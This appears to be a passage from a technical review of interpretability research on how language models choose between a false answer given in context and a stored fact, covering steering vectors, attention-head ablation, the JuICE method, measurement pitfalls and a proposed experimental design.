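Much of the evidence so far comes from experiments that change something inside a model and check whether the answer switches. A switch shows that the changed part can affect the answer, but not that it decides the answer in normal use. In the worked example, "Rome" beats "Paris" by 3 points under both accounts, so any change that moves the gap more than 3 points toward "Paris" will switch the answer, whether it repairs recall, blocks copying, or does something that never happens normally.

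Researchers have switched models between stored and context answers in several quite different ways, at different layers and tokens, so it is hard to conclude from any one successful switch that they have found the mechanism.

### Steering between copying and recall

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state. Farahani and colleagues, whose steering brought back many stored answers in Gemma2-2B, built their vector from pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. For Elkhorn Ridge in Antarctica, the relevant sentence placed the ridge in the Americas. The irrelevant one described the Americas as a source of seeds for gardeners and didn't mention the ridge. GPT-5 mini wrote 7,642 such pairs, covering 27 kinds of fact. At a chosen layer and token, the vector v and the steered state h′ are:

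v = (average state in irrelevant sentences) − (average state in relevant sentences)

h′ = h + α × v

A positive strength α should make the model treat a passage as irrelevant, and a negative α as relevant. The study tested Gemma2-2B, OLMo-2 1B, and T5Gemma-2B, which processes the prompt in a separate encoder before writing an answer.

| | Restoring recall | Inducing copying |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | States the false answer as a fact about the subject | Mentions the false answer without linking it to the subject |
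| Strength that worked best | +30 | −3 |
| Tokens where steering worked | Only those of the false answer | The false answer, the subject or the last token |
| Best layer in Gemma2-2B | 6 | 12 |
| Effect on fluency | Sharp loss | Little change |
| Best success rates, passage before question | 43% to 70% | 3% to 31% |

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. This holds for the strength needed, the choice of tokens and the damage to fluency, but the success rates in the last row show the opposite. When the question came first, the rate of restored recall peaked at 25% to 74%. The paper is inconsistent about copying in that order. A figure caption gives 15% to 46% as rates of induced copying, but the text treats similar numbers as rates of recall before steering.

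The strengths of 30 and 3 are also hard to compare. Restoring recall required overcoming a direct false statement, while inducing copying started from a vague sentence such as "Official logs include the Rome entry." The vectors came from different layers too, and their strengths are hard to interpret without knowing each vector's length.

### Whether the asymmetry points to suppressed recall

Recall may be hard to restore whether the passage suppressed stored knowledge or attention overrode it. Override would have this effect if the passage set off strong copying that the experimenter had to block first.

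The steering vector probably affects both processes. The relevant sentences link the false answer to the subject, and the irrelevant ones don't, so adding the vector at "Rome" may remove the link between Rome and the Eiffel Tower. The final position would then be less likely to copy "Rome", and the later mention of the tower would be less likely to take in anything from the passage, so the model would answer "Paris" again under either account.

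The instructions may also contribute. They told the models to copy the answer from the passage if it was there and otherwise to answer from their own knowledge, so a model that no longer treats the passage as relevant would be following instructions by giving the stored answer.

To see what steering changed, Farahani and colleagues measured the highest share of attention any head gave to the false answer and to the subject. They also projected MLP outputs onto the vectors of the true and false answers, and used the logit lens to track both answers through the layers. In Gemma2-2B, steering at the false answer's tokens reduced attention to that answer and increased attention to the subject. The true answer then overtook the false one. The MLPs' support for the true answer showed only a small, statistically weak increase.

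The attention result is compatible with suppression at extraction, where heads that read "Rome" have less attention left for the tower's name. The weak MLP result doesn't clearly support suppression during enrichment, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because MLPs can add information to a name's vector that scores low as a next word until a later head extracts it.

Steering at the subject or the last token gives a better hint of suppression, because it reduced copying without bringing back the stored answer, much as removing the copying in the suppression example gives "London". But the subject's vector holds the information the model needs for recall, and the model extracts the answer at the last token. A steering vector strong enough to stop copying at either position could also damage recall.

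### A single direction and a set of features

Farahani and colleagues think steering fails at the last token because the model is already relying on the passage by then. But two earlier studies successfully steered larger models at that token, so the failure may come from the steering vector instead.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal that controls whether a model answers from the context or from stored knowledge. They gave the model a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to follow the statement or to ignore it. They counted a statement-question pair as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions. After fine-tuning, an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B got about 95% of pairs right when used as the baseline for steering.

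Swapping attention outputs at the last token in layers 12 to 16 was enough to swap the answer. Minder and colleagues then trained a single direction u, of length 1, in the state after layer 16. They removed the state's existing component along u and set a new one:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + c × u

With c at 6, the model should give the context answer, and at −6 the stored answer. With no instruction in the prompt, the model gave both correct answers for 83% of pairs. The version without the extra fine-tuning reached 73% using the same direction, far better than it did with only the written instructions.

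This direction was trained to switch the answer, so its success in the fine-tuned model is unsurprising. It also works in a model without that training, which is better evidence that the direction was already in use. Versions of Llama that separated the two instructions more widely along u also performed better (a correlation of 0.908). But those prompts included explicit instructions, so the correlation doesn't show that the same signal determines the answer in an ordinary conflict, where the prompt doesn't say what to trust.

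In the same study, patching could not transfer the stored answer or the context answer without including layer 24. Minder and colleagues hypothesise that this layer loads one answer or the other depending on the signal. If so, the tower's vector could contain "Paris" as usual, but the model would never extract it. That would be suppression at extraction with enrichment intact, which neither account describes well. However, the experiment patched all the attention heads in a layer together, so different heads in layer 24 could be loading the two answers.

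Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, steered models with features from sparse autoencoders instead of a single direction. They sorted conflict prompts by which answer the model gave and looked for the features whose activity best predicted that choice. To steer towards stored answers, they subtracted features associated with following the passage and added features associated with ignoring it, and they did the reverse to steer towards context answers. They made all the changes at the last token, mostly in middle layers.

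| Model, on NQ-Swap | Stored answers: before / after | Context answers: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2% / 43.8% | 41.7% / 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6% / 47.5% | 42.7% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.3% / 44.1% | 46.0% / 73.8% |

Steering towards the stored answer was again less effective than steering towards the context answer, as it was with the other methods Zhao and colleagues compared. They attribute this to the models' existing preference for context. Exact wording may also matter, since a model can copy the context answer letter for letter but has to produce the stored answer from memory.

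When the researchers only subtracted features, the models gave neither the stored nor the context answer on any question. The simplest explanation is that subtraction alone left the models unable to answer properly, since the context answer vanished even when the features removed were those for using stored knowledge. So the stored answer's failure to return after the removal of features for using the passage does not prove suppression, though someone expecting override might have predicted that it would return.

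### Attention heads that support both answers

Steering a model's whole hidden state doesn't require knowing which components produced it, but work on individual attention heads does. Such work often divides heads into "context heads" and "memory heads". Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head can move from one group to the other when the passage changes.

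They compared prompts about capitals that contained one false sentence with prompts that contained a paragraph of persuasive false evidence. The table shows how the probability of each answer changed, in percentage points, when they removed four influential attention heads from Gemma, one at a time.

| Head removed | One sentence: context / stored | Paragraph: context / stored |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 / −3 | +4 / −3 |
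| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 / −4 | +8 / −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 / −8 | −17 / +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 / −3 | −13 / +7 |

When the prompt contained one false sentence, removing any of these heads made the context answer more likely, so they had been favouring the stored answer. (The paper calls them context heads, which seems to reverse the labels.) When the prompt contained the paragraph, removing either of the last two heads made the context answer less likely. A researcher who classified these heads using only one kind of prompt would therefore get their role wrong for the other kind.

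A broader test in the same study is less convincing. Removing almost any layer's attention or MLP lowered the stored answer's probability when the prompt had no conflict and raised it when the prompt had a persuasive paragraph. General damage could produce the same pattern, because a probability already close to 100% or zero has little room to move further in that direction.

The effects of removing individual heads also did not sum to the effect of removing them together. With the paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of 3%. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%. Removing the top ten raised it only to 14%, even though removing any one of them alone had increased it. A head's output depends on what earlier heads have written, so removing several heads changes what the later ones do.

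Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid this. They scale each head's output up or down on four examples and keep a few heads whose effect is never harmful in any type of prompt. The model then runs once normally, and the method saves those heads' outputs before any interference. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, with a negative scale for heads that favour the unwanted answer.

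The next table gives average accuracy on six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and company founders. "Head removal" is Jin and colleagues' method, here using 200 examples to choose the heads.

| Model and method | No conflict | One false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, head removal | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma, JuICE with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
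| Gemma, JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, head removal | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, JuICE with one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

Li and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capital cities, but the method also worked on unrelated facts. With different heads and scales, the method made models follow passages more often, raising Gemma's average on five tasks from 45.0% to 66.2%.

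These results show impressive control over the model's answers, and even a persuasive paragraph leaves most stored answers recoverable. But recall may not have been at full strength, because JuICE can add output from heads that favour the stored answer, which could make up for weakened recall.

### How one head can do two jobs

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for dual-role heads. Their model has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. It has to recall an answer associated with a subject and continue a repeated pattern, as induction heads do. They prove that the second-layer head can do both tasks, and that training can produce such a head in an even simpler version of the model.

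When the prompt sets the tasks against each other, four numbers decide the result. C₁ and C₂ control how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject. C₃ controls how strongly it promotes the copied word, and C₄ how strongly it promotes the stored answer. The copied word wins when:

exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

Suppose C₁ is 2, C₂ is 1, C₃ is 1 and C₄ is 2. The left side is about 7.4 and the right about 5.4, so the head favours "Rome". If we ignore attention to other words, the head gives 73% of its attention to "Rome" and 27% to the tower. "Rome" receives a score of 0.73 and "Paris" 0.54. Without "Rome" in the prompt, all of that attention would go to the tower, and "Paris" would receive a score of 2.

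In this small model, one head's division of attention both adds support for the context answer and weakens extraction of the stored one, so override and suppression happen together. Experiments would have to show whether large models work this way, but calling this head a context head or a memory head would describe only half of what it does.

It also explains how running the model twice could help. If an experimenter removes the first-layer head, the second head can no longer find "Rome" by matching the pattern and starts extracting "Paris" instead. Also removing the second head would then delete the stored answer. JuICE instead subtracts the second head's output from the original run, which mostly supported "Rome", and leaves its new support for "Paris" in place.

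### Ways the measurements can mislead

A head that attends strongly to a word may lower that word's score instead of copying it. McDougall and colleagues examined places in ordinary text where the negative head L10H7 attended strongly to a token. In 78% of them, that token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. A measure of the highest attention to "Rome", like the one Farahani and colleagues used, could therefore pick out a head that lowers the logit of "Rome". Measuring the head's effect on that logit avoids this mistake.

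The logit lens can also misread intermediate layers. Minder and colleagues use the model itself to translate an intermediate state into a word, and they cite evidence that this works better than the logit lens. Even so, a low score for "Paris" halfway through a model does not necessarily mean that recall has failed. In experiments by Geva and colleagues, later attention heads extracted attributes that ranked low in the subject's vector.

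Self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a part that was removed, can distort the results of ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads, a later layer seemed to take over its work, so a component's direct contribution to the output was a poor guide to the effect of removing it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that compensation also occurred across ordinary training text when single heads were removed, but it was partial and noisy.

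Experimenters also mean different things by "removing" a head. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the common methods as setting a component to different levels of activity. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score for "Rome" in the prompt being studied, 1 on average over many prompts, and 6 in some other prompt. Setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value in the other prompt makes it add 0, 1 or 6. The last would strengthen the copying that the experimenter meant to remove.

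A preference margin doesn't show which of the two answers changed, or whether the probability of other words changed too. In Gemma, with one false sentence, removing head 0 in layer 8 raised the context answer's probability by 18 points but lowered the stored answer's by only 3, so the other 15 points must have come from other words. The margin would show a real shift towards the context answer, but we might wrongly conclude that the head had mainly been supporting the stored answer.

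Strong interventions can also push a model outside its normal range. When Farahani and colleagues steered models at strengths of +100 and −100, the models stopped writing coherent text but often scored high because their output still contained the right words. Copying a state from a real run is usually safer than multiplying a vector by a large number, but it can still create a combination of states that the model never produces itself. Researchers should therefore also check that the same intervention leaves answers unchanged on prompts without a conflict.

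### A test that could separate the accounts

Paraselli and colleagues came closest to a decisive test when they blocked attention from a name to the passage and then held the MLP outputs at the name fixed. But they took those outputs from the conflict run and reported the preference margin. They also left the final position able to copy from the passage. A stronger design would block the copying and restore the enrichment, first separately and then together, and report each answer's logit.

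The researcher would start with factual questions that the model answers correctly. They would then measure recall strength when each question appears alone, with the false passage, and with an unrelated passage of the same length, using several unsupported answers as the baseline.

The next step uses four versions of the conflict run. To cut the copying, the researcher sets the final position's attention weights on "Rome" to zero after the softmax, so that the removed attention isn't redistributed to the tower's name. To restore the enrichment, they replace the MLP outputs at the tower's name with those from the run with the unrelated passage, where the name is at the same position. If the passage mentions the tower after "Rome", the MLP outputs at that mention need to be replaced in the same way.

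The table uses the invented scores to predict the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", assuming that the unrelated passage leaves recall intact. The logit of "London" is always 3. Partial suppression lowers the score from recall by 4 points instead of 6. Under relayed copying, the MLPs at the name still recall "Paris" but also pass on support for "Rome".

| Cause of the false answer | No intervention | Copying cut | Enrichment restored | Both |
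|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 8 / 11: Rome | 8 / 0: Paris | 8 / 11: Rome | 8 / 0: Paris |
| Suppression during enrichment | 2 / 5: Rome | 2 / 0: London | 8 / 5: Paris | 8 / 0: Paris |
| Partial suppression during enrichment | 4 / 7: Rome | 4 / 0: Paris | 8 / 7: Paris | 8 / 0: Paris |
| Suppression at extraction | 2 / 5: Rome | 2 / 0: London | 2 / 5: Rome | 2 / 0: London |
| Relayed copying | 8 / 11: Rome | 8 / 6: Paris | 8 / 5: Paris | 8 / 0: Paris |

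Partial suppression and relayed copying produce the same four answers, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart from the answers alone. The researcher could tell them apart by recording the logits, because the logit for "Paris" starts at 4 in one case and 8 in the other.

Crossing the two interventions also provides a check on self-repair. For each answer, let S be its logit minus the average logit of the unsupported answers. The researcher can then calculate:

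interaction = S(both) − S(copying cut) − S(enrichment restored) + S(no intervention)

This is zero for both answers in every row of the table because the invented effects simply add up. In a real model, a value far from zero would mean that one intervention changed the other's effect, perhaps because later components compensated. The researcher could then no longer treat the logit changes as separate measurements of copying and recall.
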